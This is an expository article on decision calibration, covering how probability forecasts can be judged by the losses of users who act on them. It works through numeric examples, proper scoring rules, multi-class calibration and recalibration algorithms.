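# Decision calibration: judging probability forecasts by the decisions they support

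## What a calibrated forecast offers someone who must act

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to an event whose outcome is not yet known, such as rain tomorrow, a disease in a patient or an error in a computer model's answer. Decision calibration judges forecasts by the results for people who act on them, whereas the usual method compares the probabilities with what happened. Suppose someone treats the stated probability as true and chooses the action with the lowest expected loss. The forecast passes if their average loss matches what the forecast led them to expect, and if they could not have done better by using the forecast in some other way.

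The term "decision calibration" comes from *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021). Its motivating case is a company that sells one diagnostic model to many healthcare providers, each with its own treatments and costs. The company does not know these, and it has probably trained the model to minimise a standard error measure that matches no provider's costs. If the model's probabilities were exactly right, this would not matter, because true probabilities lead to the best decisions whatever the costs. In practice they are never exactly right, so the providers need a weaker assurance that a company can give.

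The older idea of calibration developed largely in weather forecasting. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, points out that weather forecasters work for long periods under fairly stable conditions and build up archives of forecasts and outcomes. Anyone with such an archive can check whether it rained on about 60% of the days with a 60% forecast.

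A predictor is a rule that gives a probability for each possible outcome of a case. A decision maker is someone with a set of actions and a loss for each pair of action and outcome. When there are only two outcomes, a single number describes the whole forecast, but forecasts over many outcomes are harder to calibrate and check.

### A user who can act or check

Suppose a user must decide whether to act on each of a model's answers or check it first. Acting on a right answer has a loss of 0, acting on a wrong one has a loss of 3, and checking has a loss of 1 either way. If an answer is right with probability p, the average loss from acting on it is 3 × (1 − p), which is below 1 when p is above 2/3. The user should therefore act when p is above 2/3 and check when it is below.

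Half of the questions are easy for the model, and it answers 90% of them correctly. It answers 30% of the hard half correctly, so it is right 60% of the time overall. The user cannot tell which questions are easy and sees only the probability that a predictor attaches to each answer.

A base-rate predictor gives every case the same probability, the overall frequency of the outcome, which here is 0.6. This is below two thirds, so the user checks every answer and incurs a loss of 1.00 on each.

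The true predictor gives 0.9 to the easy answers and 0.3 to the hard ones. The user acts on the easy answers, for an average loss of 3 × 0.1 = 0.3, and checks the hard ones, for a loss of 1. The average loss over all answers is 0.65.

An overconfident predictor gives 0.99 to the easy answers and 0.7 to the hard ones. Both numbers exceed two thirds, so the user acts on every answer. The forecasts lead the user to expect a loss of 0.03 on an easy answer and 0.90 on a hard one, or 0.465 on average. The actual expected losses are 0.3 and 2.1, which average 1.20.

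| Predictor | Easy answers | Hard answers | User's choice | Loss computed from the forecasts | Loss suffered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-rate | 0.6 | 0.6 | check everything | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| True | 0.9 | 0.3 | act on easy, check hard | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Overconfident | 0.99 | 0.7 | act on everything | 0.465 | 1.20 |

The overconfident predictor ranks the answers correctly, giving every easy answer a higher probability than every hard one. But its user still does worse than someone who ignores the forecasts and checks every answer.

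### Calibration and its two guarantees

A predictor is calibrated if, for every probability v it uses, the outcome occurs in a fraction v of the cases that receive v. The true predictor is calibrated because 90% of the answers at 0.9 are right and 30% of those at 0.3 are right. The base-rate predictor is also calibrated, because it uses only the value 0.6 and 60% of all answers are right. The overconfident predictor is miscalibrated at both of its values.

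One calibrated predictor thus gives a hard answer a probability of 0.3, while another gives it 0.6. Gopalan and Hu (2025) explain in their survey, *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, why both can be calibrated. The two predictors sort the cases into different groups, and calibration concerns averages over a group, so it does not determine one correct probability for an individual case.

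The best response to a forecast is the action with the lowest expected loss, assuming the stated probability is correct. For the user above, that means acting when the stated probability exceeds 2/3. Zhao and colleagues name two things a decision maker wants from best responding. The first is no regret, meaning that best responding does at least as well as any other rule in a stated set. The second is an accurate loss estimate, meaning that the average loss computed from the forecasts equals the average loss suffered.

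For yes-or-no outcomes, calibration delivers both, and the set of rivals can contain every rule that uses the forecast alone. The proof is short. Sort the cases into groups by the probability v that they receive. A rule that looks only at the forecast cannot distinguish two cases in the same group, so it takes the same action in all of them. (It could also choose by lot among several actions, but that only averages their losses and cannot beat the best of them.) Because the predictor is calibrated, the outcome occurs in a fraction v of the group, and the average loss from taking action a there is

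v × (loss of a if the outcome occurs) + (1 − v) × (loss of a if it does not).

Anyone who takes the forecast at face value computes exactly this quantity before acting, and the best response is by definition the action that minimizes it. No rival can do better in any group, so none can do better overall. The loss estimate is also correct, because the same equality makes the loss computed in advance equal to the loss suffered.

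Gopalan and Hu also prove the converse, that if best responding is optimal for every decision task, the predictor must be calibrated. They use a task in which the action is a number between 0 and 1 and the loss is its squared distance from the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. The best response is to repeat the forecast. The loss that the decision maker could have avoided by using the forecast differently equals the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies. If best responding is optimal, this avoidable loss is zero, so the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies.

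The guarantee covers a very wide range of people because the proof doesn't depend on their particular losses or how many actions they can choose from. But it has three limits. First, it compares acting on the forecast only with rival rules that also use nothing but the forecast. Someone with the base-rate predictor who can also recognise hard questions could act on the easy answers, check the rest and incur a loss of 0.65, and calibration doesn't guarantee that they won't regret failing to do so. Second, the loss may depend only on the action and the outcome. If mistakes on hard questions are worse than mistakes on easy ones, the calculation within a group no longer holds. Third, the guarantee holds only on average. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, describes this as a drawback of acting through a predictor, because the best action for a whole group may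 be a poor one for a particular member.

Miscalibration can break either guarantee while leaving the other intact. Suppose a more cautious user loses 5 by acting on a wrong answer and still loses 1 by checking. This user acts when the forecast is above 0.8. With the overconfident predictor, the user acts at 0.99 and checks at 0.7, which are also the best choices under the true probabilities. The average loss is 0.75, and no other use of the forecast would lower it. However, the forecasts imply a loss of only 0.525, so this user has no regret but underestimates the loss.

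The opposite case is an underconfident predictor that gives the first user 0.5 for the easy answers and 0.4 for the hard ones. The user checks everything, expecting a loss of 1.00, and that is the actual loss. The estimate is accurate only because the loss from checking does not depend on the answer. The user could have reduced the loss to 0.65 by acting on the answers given 0.5 and checking those given 0.4.

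An accurate estimate of the loss from decisions matters most when outcomes arrive late or never. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a hospital that cannot follow up all of its patients. The hospital may never learn the actual loss from its decisions, so it can plan only with the estimate computed from the forecasts.

A decision maker who does see outcomes can also learn to correct the forecasts. Over time, the user of the overconfident predictor could notice that the observed frequency is 0.3 when the forecast is 0.7, and 0.9 when it is 0.99, and start checking the answers at 0.7. The loss would fall from 1.20 to 0.65. A function that changes a predictor's stated probabilities without looking at the cases again is called post-processing, and the simplest kind replaces each stated probability with the frequency observed at it. Gopalan and Hu show that someone who has only the forecast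 can do no better than best respond to this corrected version. Acting on the uncorrected forecast adds 0.55 to the user's loss in this example.

### How far from calibrated

Real predictors are almost never perfectly calibrated. The most common measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between each stated probability and the frequency observed at that probability. For the overconfident predictor, the gap is 0.09 on the easy answers and 0.40 on the hard ones, so its ECE is 0.245. The base-rate predictor and the true predictor both have an ECE of zero.

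A forecast's ECE does not translate directly into any user's loss. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, describe a rain forecast that gives 0.4 on half of the days and 0.6 on the other half. It rains on 20% of the days at 0.4 and on 80% of the days at 0.6, so the ECE is 0.2. Someone who minds carrying an umbrella on a dry day as much as being without one on a rainy day takes it when the forecast is at least 0.5. Correcting 0.4 to 0.2 and 0.6 to 0.8 changes none of these choices, so the miscalibration causes this person no loss. Miscalibration hurts a user with two actions only when it puts the stated probability on the wrong side of that user's threshold. In the worked example, the 0.7 harms the user whose threshold is 2/3, because the true probability is 0.3. It does not harm the more cautious user, whose threshold of 0.8 is above both probabilities. Other users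 have other thresholds, and one can also ask how much the worst-off of them could lose.

ECE is also awkward to compute from data. When a predictor states only two values, as in the example, we can count how often the answers at each value were right, and a few hundred answers give a fair estimate. But most modern predictors produce a different number for almost every case, which leaves no groups to count within. The usual remedy is to divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins and treat all the forecasts in a bin as the same. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, did this with daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, and plotted observed frequencies against stated probabilities. The same forecasts produced drastically different plots with nine, ten and eleven bins. Their own method chooses the bins automatically, on the assumption that the true frequency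 never falls as the stated probability rises.

Even without binning, the ECE is unstable by definition. Gopalan and Hu construct an example with two equally common cases, one in which the outcome always occurs and one in which it never does. A predictor that gives both cases 0.5 is perfectly calibrated. If the forecasts change slightly, to 0.501 for the case that always occurs and 0.499 for the other, the two cases no longer share a group, the observed frequencies become 1 and 0, and the ECE jumps from zero to 0.499. Yet the forecasts are, if anything, more useful than before, since they now distinguish the cases. Binning does not help much here, because the measured error is either zero or close to one half, depending on whether the number of bins is odd or even.

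### Proper scoring rules and the split of squared error

Another tradition scores each forecast against its outcome and averages the scores. A badly chosen score can reward misreporting. Suppose a forecaster believes that an answer is right with probability 0.6, and the penalty is the absolute difference between report and outcome. The expected penalty is 0.48 for reporting 0.6 but 0.40 for reporting 1, so the forecaster does best by claiming certainty. A scoring rule is proper if reporting the true probability gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other report does equally well. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not game, and to John McCarthy, who stated the general condition in 1956.

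Brier's score is the squared error: (v − 1)² if the outcome occurs and v² if it does not, with low values being good. If the outcome occurs with probability q, a report of v has the expected score

q(1 − v)² + (1 − q)v² = (v − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term on the right does not depend on the report, and the first is zero only at v = q, so squared error is strictly proper.

The same identity, applied to each group of cases that share a forecast v, splits a predictor's squared error into two parts. If q is the frequency observed in a group, the first part is the average of (v − q)². This is the calibration term, and it is zero exactly when the predictor is calibrated. The second part is the average of q(1 − q), a remainder that depends on how well the predictor sorts the cases, not on the numbers it attaches to them. For the base-rate predictor the remainder is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The true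 predictor's two groups have remainders of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, which average 0.15. The overconfident predictor sorts the answers into the same two groups, so its remainder is also 0.15, but it has a calibration term of 0.084 as well.

| Predictor | Calibration term | Remainder | Squared error | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-rate | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.673 |
| True | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.468 |
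| Overconfident | 0.084 | 0.15 | 0.234 | 0.710 |

Bröcker derives a version of this split that holds for every strictly proper score and any finite number of outcomes. In this version, the remainder equals the uncertainty of the outcome minus a term for how far the observed frequencies in the groups spread around the base rate. Here the uncertainty is 0.24 for every forecaster, and the spread term is 0.09 for the true and the overconfident predictor and zero for the base-rate predictor.

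The overconfident predictor has a lower squared error than the base-rate predictor, 0.234 against 0.24, but it gives a higher loss, 1.20 against 1.00, to the user who loses 3 by acting on a wrong answer. Both rankings are correct. The loss of a user who best responds to the forecast is also a proper score, though not a strictly proper one, because the forecast affects it only by falling on one side or the other of the user's threshold. Like squared error, this loss can be split into two parts. Of the 1.20, 0.65 is the lowest loss possible with this sorting of the answers, and 0.55 is due to miscalibration. For this user, miscalibration adds more loss than the sorting removes relative to the base-rate predictor, whereas in squared error it adds slightly less.

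Squared error gives a different result because it averages over many users. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) shows that the Brier score is proportional to the average regret over all ratios between the harms of the two kinds of mistake, with every ratio weighted equally. In the worked example, this means spreading users evenly over all thresholds between 0 and 1. Below 0.6 the two predictors do equally well, because everyone acts on everything. Between 0.6 and 0.7, which includes the threshold of 2/3, the base-rate predictor is better because its users check, while the overconfident predictor's users still act on hard answers. Between 0.7 and 0.9 the overconfident predictor is better, because its users act only on the easy answers. Between 0.9 and 0.99 it is worse, because its users still act on easy answers although a 10% failure rate is more than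 they can tolerate. With all thresholds weighted equally, the overconfident predictor's gain between 0.7 and 0.9 slightly exceeds its combined losses in the bands on either side.

A different weighting can reverse the ranking. The logarithmic score, the other common choice, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. It is also an average of regret over cost ratios, but it gives much more weight to extreme ratios, including those of the users with thresholds between 0.9 and 0.99. On this score the overconfident predictor does worse than the base-rate predictor, at 0.710 against 0.673. Waghmare and Ziegel explain that the forecaster who reports the true probabilities does best under every proper score, but different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. They conclude that one has to choose the score to suit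 the application.

The effect is familiar in operational weather forecasting. ECMWF, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, compared its single high-resolution forecast with its ensemble, a set of parallel runs from which forecasters derive probabilities. It rated each by its value to users with different ratios of the cost of precautions to the loss they prevent. The ensemble had greater value than the single forecast at every ratio. For users with a high or a low ratio, the single forecast had no value, and they would have decided better from long-run averages. A forecast of "rain" or "no rain" amounts to a probability of 1 or 0, which is the most extreme form of overconfidence.

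### Why calibration alone does not reward information

The base-rate predictor has no calibration error of any kind. It satisfies the no-regret guarantee for every decision maker, and the loss computed from it is always accurate. Yet the user in the worked example is no better off with it than with no predictor, since either way they know only that the model is right 60% of the time. The definition of calibration does not distinguish the base-rate predictor from the true predictor. The no-regret guarantee only compares different ways of using the same forecast. A forecast that never varies can be used in very few ways, and its user has no regret because none of the alternatives is better.

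Calibration is also a weak requirement to impose on a forecaster, because anyone who can estimate how often the event happens overall can meet it without examining a single case. Gopalan and Hu therefore say that calibration is not enough on its own to measure a predictor's quality.

The base-rate predictor lacks sharpness, which Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) define in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* as the concentration of the forecast distributions. For a yes-or-no outcome, concentrated forecasts are those close to 0 or 1. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, whereas calibration depends on forecasts and outcomes jointly, so one can measure sharpness before the outcomes occur. Sharpness alone is worth little. The overconfident predictor is sharper than the true one, because 0.99 and 0.7 are on average more concentrated than 0.9 and 0.3, but it became sharper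 by overstating the probabilities. Gneiting and colleagues therefore recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration.

A calibrated predictor's forecasts must average out to the base rate, here 0.6. If some move towards 1, others must move towards 0, and each must still match how often the answers given that forecast are right. A predictor can spread its forecasts this way only by identifying which answers are more likely to be right. For calibrated predictors, then, sharpness measures how far the probabilities separate likely cases from unlikely ones. It is the same quantity as the spread of 0.09 that reduces the squared error from 0.24 to 0.15.

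Bröcker defines "better informed" precisely in terms of sufficiency. One forecast is sufficient for another if someone who has the first could use it, with random draws if necessary, to produce an imitation of the second that has the same statistical relation to the outcomes. The true predictor is sufficient for the base-rate predictor because its user can report the base rate whether the forecast is 0.9 or 0.3. When both forecasts are calibrated, the better-informed one serves every decision maker at least as well. This follows from the no-regret guarantee, because best responding to a calibrated forecast does at least as well as any other way of using it, including imitating the poorer forecast and responding to that.

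Without calibration, the ordering no longer holds. The overconfident predictor is also sufficient for the base-rate predictor, yet it leads to greater losses for the user. Bröcker similarly concludes that it is impossible to say in general which of two unreliable forecasts will score better, even if one is sufficient for the other, because a lack of reliability in one may outweigh a lack of information in the other.

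Miscalibration is easier to repair than a lack of information. Given a record of outcomes, post-processing changes the overconfident predictor's 0.99 and 0.7 to 0.9 and 0.3, which reduces the user's loss to 0.65. It doesn't change the base-rate predictor, whose only value, 0.6, is already correct. A user with access to outcomes may therefore reasonably prefer the informative but miscalibrated predictor, while one who must use the forecasts unadjusted is safer with the base rate.

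## Decision calibration for people with a limited number of actions

When there are only two possible outcomes, calibration protects everyone who acts on the forecast alone, but many forecasts cover more outcomes. A classifier for skin lesions may divide its probability among seven diagnoses, and an image classifier among a thousand labels. Full calibration, which some papers call distribution calibration or canonical calibration, extends the requirement to these forecasts. Among all the cases that receive a particular list of probabilities, each outcome must occur as often as the list states. Full calibration gives every user no regret and an accurate loss estimate, by the same proof as for two outcomes.

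It is hard to check, because observing a frequency takes several cases with the same forecast, and the number of possible forecasts grows very quickly with the number of classes. If every probability is a multiple of 0.1, there are 11 possible forecasts over two classes, 8,008 over seven and about 3 × 10²³ over a thousand.

Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum (2024), in *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration*, proved that any test of full calibration needs an amount of data exponential in the number of classes. They compare two worlds with the same large set of widely spaced forecasts, all equally common. In the first, every outcome is a fresh random draw from the stated probabilities, so the predictor is perfectly calibrated. In the second, each forecast's outcome is drawn from those probabilities once and then recurs every time that forecast appears, so the predictor is far from calibrated.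 A test can't distinguish the two worlds until some forecast occurs twice. With N equally common forecasts, a repeat takes about √N cases, as in the birthday problem, and N can be exponential in the number of classes.

### Equal losses, simulated and real

Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem by ignoring errors that no user would notice. A hospital that can only treat a lesion or leave it alone needs probabilities that are correct on average over the patients it treats and, separately, over those it does not, rather than for each of thousands of distinct forecasts.

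Their definition starts with a class of loss functions and a class of decision rules, where a decision rule assigns an action to each forecast. For any loss and any rule with the same set of actions, there are two averages to compare. The simulated loss uses an imaginary outcome for each case, drawn from the forecast, so anyone can compute it before the real outcomes are known. The true loss uses the real outcomes. The predictor is decision calibrated for these classes if, for every such pair,

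average of loss(imaginary outcome, action chosen from the forecast) = average of loss(real outcome, action chosen from the forecast).

Decision calibration is a special case of outcome indistinguishability, a broader framework that uses tests to distinguish real outcomes from simulated ones. The decision rules are usually the best responses of the users whose losses are in the class. The equality must then hold for each user's loss under that user's own best response and every other user's.

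An accurate loss estimate is simply the equality for a user's own best response. No regret follows by comparing that best response with a rival rule from the class:

true loss of the best response = simulated loss of the best response ≤ simulated loss of the rival = true loss of the rival.

The middle inequality holds because the best response minimises the simulated loss by definition. The two equalities hold by decision calibration, applied once to each rule. If they hold only to within ε, each adds at most ε to the user's regret, so the regret is at most 2ε, as Tang, Wu and colleagues (2025) show in *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions*.

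The guarantee compares each user's decision rule with the rules that would be best for others in the class. Adding users to the class therefore strengthens the guarantee for those already in it, because each new user adds another rule to the comparison. A provider can announce which class its predictor covers, and customers can check whether their own losses belong to it.

### Whom the older definitions protect

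Before 2021, most work on classifiers with many classes used weaker forms of calibration that are easy to check. Zhao and colleagues prove that each of these forms is equivalent to decision calibration for a particular group of users.

| Form of calibration | What must match the observed frequency | Users it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | the probability of the most likely class | those who either give an answer or say "I don't know" |
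| Classwise | the probability of each class, taken separately | those who weigh false positives against false negatives for one class |
| Full | the whole list of probabilities | everyone |

Confidence calibration is decision calibration for users who lose 0 for a right label, 1 for a wrong one and a fixed amount β for declining to answer. Their best response is to name the most likely class when its probability exceeds 1 − β and to decline otherwise. Declining always loses β, so the simulated and true losses can differ only on the cases they answer. The losses agree if the average top probability in those cases equals the fraction of answers that are right. If this holds for every β, subtracting the total above one threshold from the total above another shows that it also holds between any two thresholds, which is confidence calibration. The user who either acts on a model's answer or checks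 it belongs to this group, since dividing that user's losses of 3 and 1 by 3 gives β = 1/3 and a threshold of 2/3. A dermatologist for whom missing a melanoma is worse than removing a harmless mole does not, because the group's loss is the same for every wrong label.

Classwise calibration covers users with a question about a single class, such as whether a lesion is a melanoma. They can say yes, say no or decline, and they can attach any costs to the two kinds of error. Gopalan and colleagues point out that the protection breaks down as soon as a question concerns two classes together. Suppose a classifier has four labels and uses four forecasts equally often:

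| Forecast for cat, dog, car, boat | Observed frequencies | Stated probability of an animal | Observed frequency of an animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.1, 0.4, 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.1, 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.0, 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The classifier is classwise calibrated. For example, "cat" has a probability of 0.4 in the first two rows, and the observed frequencies of 0.3 and 0.5 average 0.4. Suppose a user wants to act on images of animals, and loses 3 by acting on anything else and 1 by checking. The user acts on the first row, where the stated probability of an animal is 0.8, and checks the rest. The forecasts imply an average loss of 0.90, but the actual average is 1.05, and the user would have lost only 1.00 by checking everything. So this user also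 has regret and a wrong estimate of the loss.

### Reducing many users to flat cuts

Full calibration is so demanding because it has to protect even users with exponentially many actions. Most people choose among only a few, so Zhao and colleagues consider all loss functions with K actions, where K might be 2 or 3. This class is still infinite, but a simple geometric condition covers all of it.

The possible forecasts over C classes form the probability simplex, which is a triangle when there are three classes. An action's expected loss is the sum of each class's probability times the loss in that class. Comparing two actions therefore depends on a weighted sum of the probabilities, so the boundary between forecasts that favour one action and those that favour the other is flat. A user's K actions divide the simplex into K flat-sided regions, one for each action. For the user interested in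 animals, the boundary lies where the probabilities of "cat" and "dog" add up to 2/3.

Next, consider everyone who might apply a loss to the same K regions. Code each outcome as a list with a 1 for the class that occurred and 0 elsewhere, so that it can be subtracted from the forecast. The user who suffers the largest gap between simulated and true loss is the one whose losses line up with the average error in each region. For losses of a fixed size, that largest gap equals

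the sum over the K regions of ‖average of (outcome − forecast), counting cases outside the region as 0‖,

where the bars denote the length of the list as a vector. A predictor is decision calibrated to within ε if this sum is at most ε for every way of cutting the simplex into K such regions.

The condition needs far less data because it concerns only K averages at a time, however many distinct forecasts there are. With N cases, the sum can be estimated for all partitions at once with an error of order K^(3/2) × C/√N, ignoring logarithms. The amount of data needed therefore grows polynomially with the number of classes, C, and the number of actions, K.

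Zhao and colleagues also show that, for any one user, a decision-calibrated predictor can be made fully calibrated without changing the user's decisions. Each forecast is replaced by the average of all the forecasts that lead this user to the same action, so the new predictor has at most K different values. Different users need different replacements, but all of them can be derived from the same decision-calibrated predictor.

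### The recalibration algorithm

An existing predictor will usually fail the test, and the algorithm repairs it in rounds:

1. Search for the partition into K regions with the largest sum of errors. Stop if the sum is at most ε.
2. In each region, compute the average difference between the outcomes and the forecasts.
3. Add that difference to every forecast in the region. If the result is not a valid set of probabilities, move it to the nearest valid one.
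4. Return to the search with the new forecasts.

Suppose that in the example with four labels the search returns the partition of the user interested in animals. The region for acting contains only the first forecast, which changes to the correct 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. In the region for checking, the average error is about 0.033 for each class, upwards for the animals and downwards for the vehicles. After the correction, the stated probability of an animal is 0.6 in the first row, about 0.57 in the next two and about 0.27 in the last. The user now checks everything, and both the expected and actual loss are 1.00. The last forecast was correct before the round and is now slightly wrong, but this doesn't harm the user because the probability is still well below the threshold. A later round will correct it only if it matters to someone with two actions.

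The proof that the algorithm stops uses squared error to measure progress. If a region contains a share w of the cases and its average error is the vector d, adding d to its forecasts reduces the squared error by w × ‖d‖². Moving a forecast to the nearest valid one can only reduce the squared error further, since every outcome is a valid forecast. Whenever the sum of errors exceeds ε, the total reduction is at least ε²/K. The squared error starts at no more than 2 and is never negative, so the algorithm runs for at most 2K/ε² rounds. With three actions (K = 3) and a tolerance of ε = 0.1, the limit is 600 rounds.

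The same argument shows that recalibration does not increase the squared error beyond a small allowance for working with a finite sample. Zhao and colleagues require this of the algorithm because the base-rate predictor satisfies the definition of decision calibration for every class of users. Without this requirement, a recalibration method could discard the model and return the base rates.

The condition on squared error rules this out only when the original model has a lower squared error than the base-rate predictor. In practice, the algorithm preserves more than the condition requires, because it shifts all the forecasts in a region together, which keeps most of the differences between them.

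### The cost of the search

The bound limits the number of rounds, but each round begins with a search over all partitions, which is the step that takes the most computation. Gopalan and colleagues show that even with two actions, this search is as hard as the well-known learning problem of finding the flat boundary that best separates two kinds of points when many of the labels are wrong. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm can do this in time polynomial in the number of classes. Decision calibration may therefore take a great deal of computation even though it needs little data.

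In practice, Zhao and colleagues approximate the sharp boundaries with gradual ones, so that a forecast near a boundary belongs partly to each region, and look for the worst partition by gradient descent. A predictor that passes for every gradual partition also passes for the sharp ones, but gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the worst partition. Tang and colleagues also point out that the correction in this version inverts a matrix estimated from data, and the inverse can be arbitrarily large, so the original proof does not carry over to finite samples. They fix this by adding a term that keeps the inverse bounded.

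Gopalan and colleagues instead weaken the requirement to make the search feasible. Their projected smooth calibration allows only tests whose weight changes gradually with the forecast. For any set of labels, such as all the animals, it ensures that the forecast's total probability for the set is close to some calibrated forecast of whether the outcome is in the set. For any fixed tolerance α, the running time is polynomial in the number of classes, but the exponent grows in proportion to 1/α. This is still far too slow with a thousand classes and a tight tolerance. They prove that no method can entirely remove the exponent's dependence on α.

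### The experiments of 2021

Zhao and colleagues tested their algorithm on image classifiers that were standard at the time. For skin lesions, they used HAM10000, a public collection of images in seven diagnostic categories, and a network with an accuracy of about 90%. They held back about 15% of the images for recalibration and 10% for the final test. To represent users whose losses the provider doesn't know, they generated 500 random loss functions with three actions, drawing every loss from a normal distribution.

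They also designed one loss function for a hospital that chooses between treating and not treating. Before recalibration, the hospital's true loss was generally much greater than the forecasts implied, but afterwards the two almost matched. Across the random losses, the average and largest gaps both shrank by more than with Dirichlet calibration, an established method that fits a single transformation to all the forecasts. The algorithm needed only about five rounds, and accuracy rose by 0.40 percentage points.

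The losses from users' decisions fell only slightly, so users mainly gained more accurate estimates of those losses. Random losses also only roughly approximate real ones, and the worst-off of 500 users may fare much better than the worst-off of all possible users.

The second test used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with between 10 and 1,000 classes. Zhao and colleagues had 40,000 images for recalibration and 10,000 for testing. With 1,000 classes, the gap between simulated and true loss still shrank, but by less. The algorithm also needed more rounds and was more prone to overfitting, which means fitting chance patterns in the recalibration data. Accuracy rose by 0.30 points on average. Dirichlet calibration did well with 10 classes but got worse much faster as the number of classes grew.

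### Averages, and what else a user might know

Like ordinary calibration, decision calibration gives guarantees only on average and only against decision rules that use the forecast alone. Zhao and colleagues warn that a hospital therefore can't promise an individual patient a low expected loss. The model's provider makes the guarantee to the hospital, which treats many patients.

Some users have information beyond the forecast, such as a doctor who knows a patient's history. Covering them would require calibrating the forecast within every subgroup they can recognise, which is known as multicalibration. Zhao and colleagues expect this to be much harder when the inputs are as complex as medical images.

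A user may have regret even relative to rules that depend only on the forecast. Suppose again that a person either acts on a model's answers or checks them. Half of the answers have a forecast of 0.7, and 60% of these are right. The other half have a forecast of 0.9, and all of these are right. The user acts on every answer. The average forecast and the average frequency are both 0.8, so the predictor is decision calibrated for this one user, who expects a loss of 0.6 and incurs it. But checking the answers at 0.7 and acting only on those at 0.9 would reduce the loss to 0.5. Calibration for all users with two actions would rule this case out, because the better rule is the best response of a user whose threshold for acting is 0.8. When there are many outcomes, however, some rules are not the best response of any user with K actions.

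Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, ask what a cautious user should do about this. The user knows the forecasts and the guarantee but not the true frequencies, so the goal is to find the rule with the smallest worst-case loss over all frequencies the guarantee allows. In the example, acting on every answer has a loss of 0.6 under any of these frequencies. Checking the answers at 0.7 could have a loss of 1.1, because the guarantee allows those answers to be always right and the answers at 0.9 to be right 60% of the time.

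Their main theorem states that this holds generally. The theorem requires that, for each action, the average forecast equal the average outcome over the cases where that action is the best response. Once a predictor satisfies these conditions, no rule based on the forecasts has a better worst case than taking them at face value. Adding further calibration conditions never changes this. The better rule in the example still exists, but a user would need outcome data to find it.

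Kiyani and colleagues also work out what to do when a predictor is not decision calibrated. If it is correct only on average within certain bins, the cautious user should act on the average forecast in the bin and ignore differences between forecasts within it. With a single bin, the user acts on the base rate.

They tested a cautious rule of this kind on forecasts of bicycle rentals and Californian house prices. The forecasts came from networks with only a weak calibration property, which follows from training on squared error. On ordinary test data, the cautious rule gave 2% to 4% less utility than the best response. When each rule was tested on the outcomes that were worst for it, the cautious rule gave 4% to 6% more utility than the best response.

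### Losses that depend on more than the average

The geometry of flat cuts relies on losses that are linear in the outcome. This is no restriction when the outcome is one of several classes, because any loss is linear once the outcome is written as a list of zeros and a single one. The restriction matters when the outcome is a quantity, such as the return on an investment, and the forecast gives only its expected value, because a risk-averse investor also cares about the chance of extreme losses.

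The usual remedy is to forecast the averages of further functions of the outcome, such as its square, until the loss is linear in these functions. Some families of losses require exponentially many functions, or infinitely many. Tang and colleagues therefore asked whether decision calibration is possible with an amount of data that does not depend on the number of functions.

If users always take the best response and the list has d entries, any test of whether a predictor is decision calibrated needs at least on the order of √d cases, even with two actions. The proof again compares two worlds, this time with d equally common forecasts. Every outcome differs from its forecast by a small amount, up or down, in the same entry. In one world the direction is random each time, and the predictor is calibrated. In the other, each forecast has its own fixed direction of error. The forecasts are placed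 so that a flat cut can split them into any two groups, so some user takes one action on exactly the forecasts that err upwards, and for that user the errors do not cancel. But a test cannot distinguish the worlds until a forecast repeats, which takes about √d cases.

The bound applies to auditing a given predictor, not to producing a calibrated one, because a predictor that always outputs the base rate is calibrated without any audit. But methods that improve an existing model need an audit in every round, so the bound is an obstacle for them.

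Tang and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that users follow a smoothed best response instead of a strict one, so that the probability of choosing an action is proportional to exp(−β × its predicted loss). Economists use this rule to describe people who usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes, especially when the options are close. A small change in the forecast then causes only a small change in behaviour, so no user can react to exactly the forecasts that are too high. For such users, their algorithm achieves decision calibration to within ε using on the order of 1/ε⁴ cases, however long the list is, without increasing the squared error.

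The smoothed rule sometimes picks a worse action, which adds at most (ln K + 1)/β to the regret when there are K actions. A larger β reduces this extra regret, but the data that Tang and colleagues require for an audit grows with β⁴. With two actions and losses between 0 and 1, keeping the extra regret below 0.05 takes a β of about 34, which makes β⁴ more than a million. The bounds do not depend on the dimension, but they require a lot of data for users who respond sharply to forecasts.

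### Checking the loss estimate alone

Another line of work drops the no-regret guarantee and keeps only the accurate loss estimate. In *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration*, Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2025) consider a user who computes an expected utility from each forecast and later receives an actual one. They sort the cases by expected utility and find the interval with the largest total difference between expected and actual utility. If this difference is small, the estimates are reliable both for cases that look good and for cases that look bad, whereas decision calibration requires only that expected and actual utility match on average. A user with poor prospects can then see that they are poor, but may not have chosen the best action.

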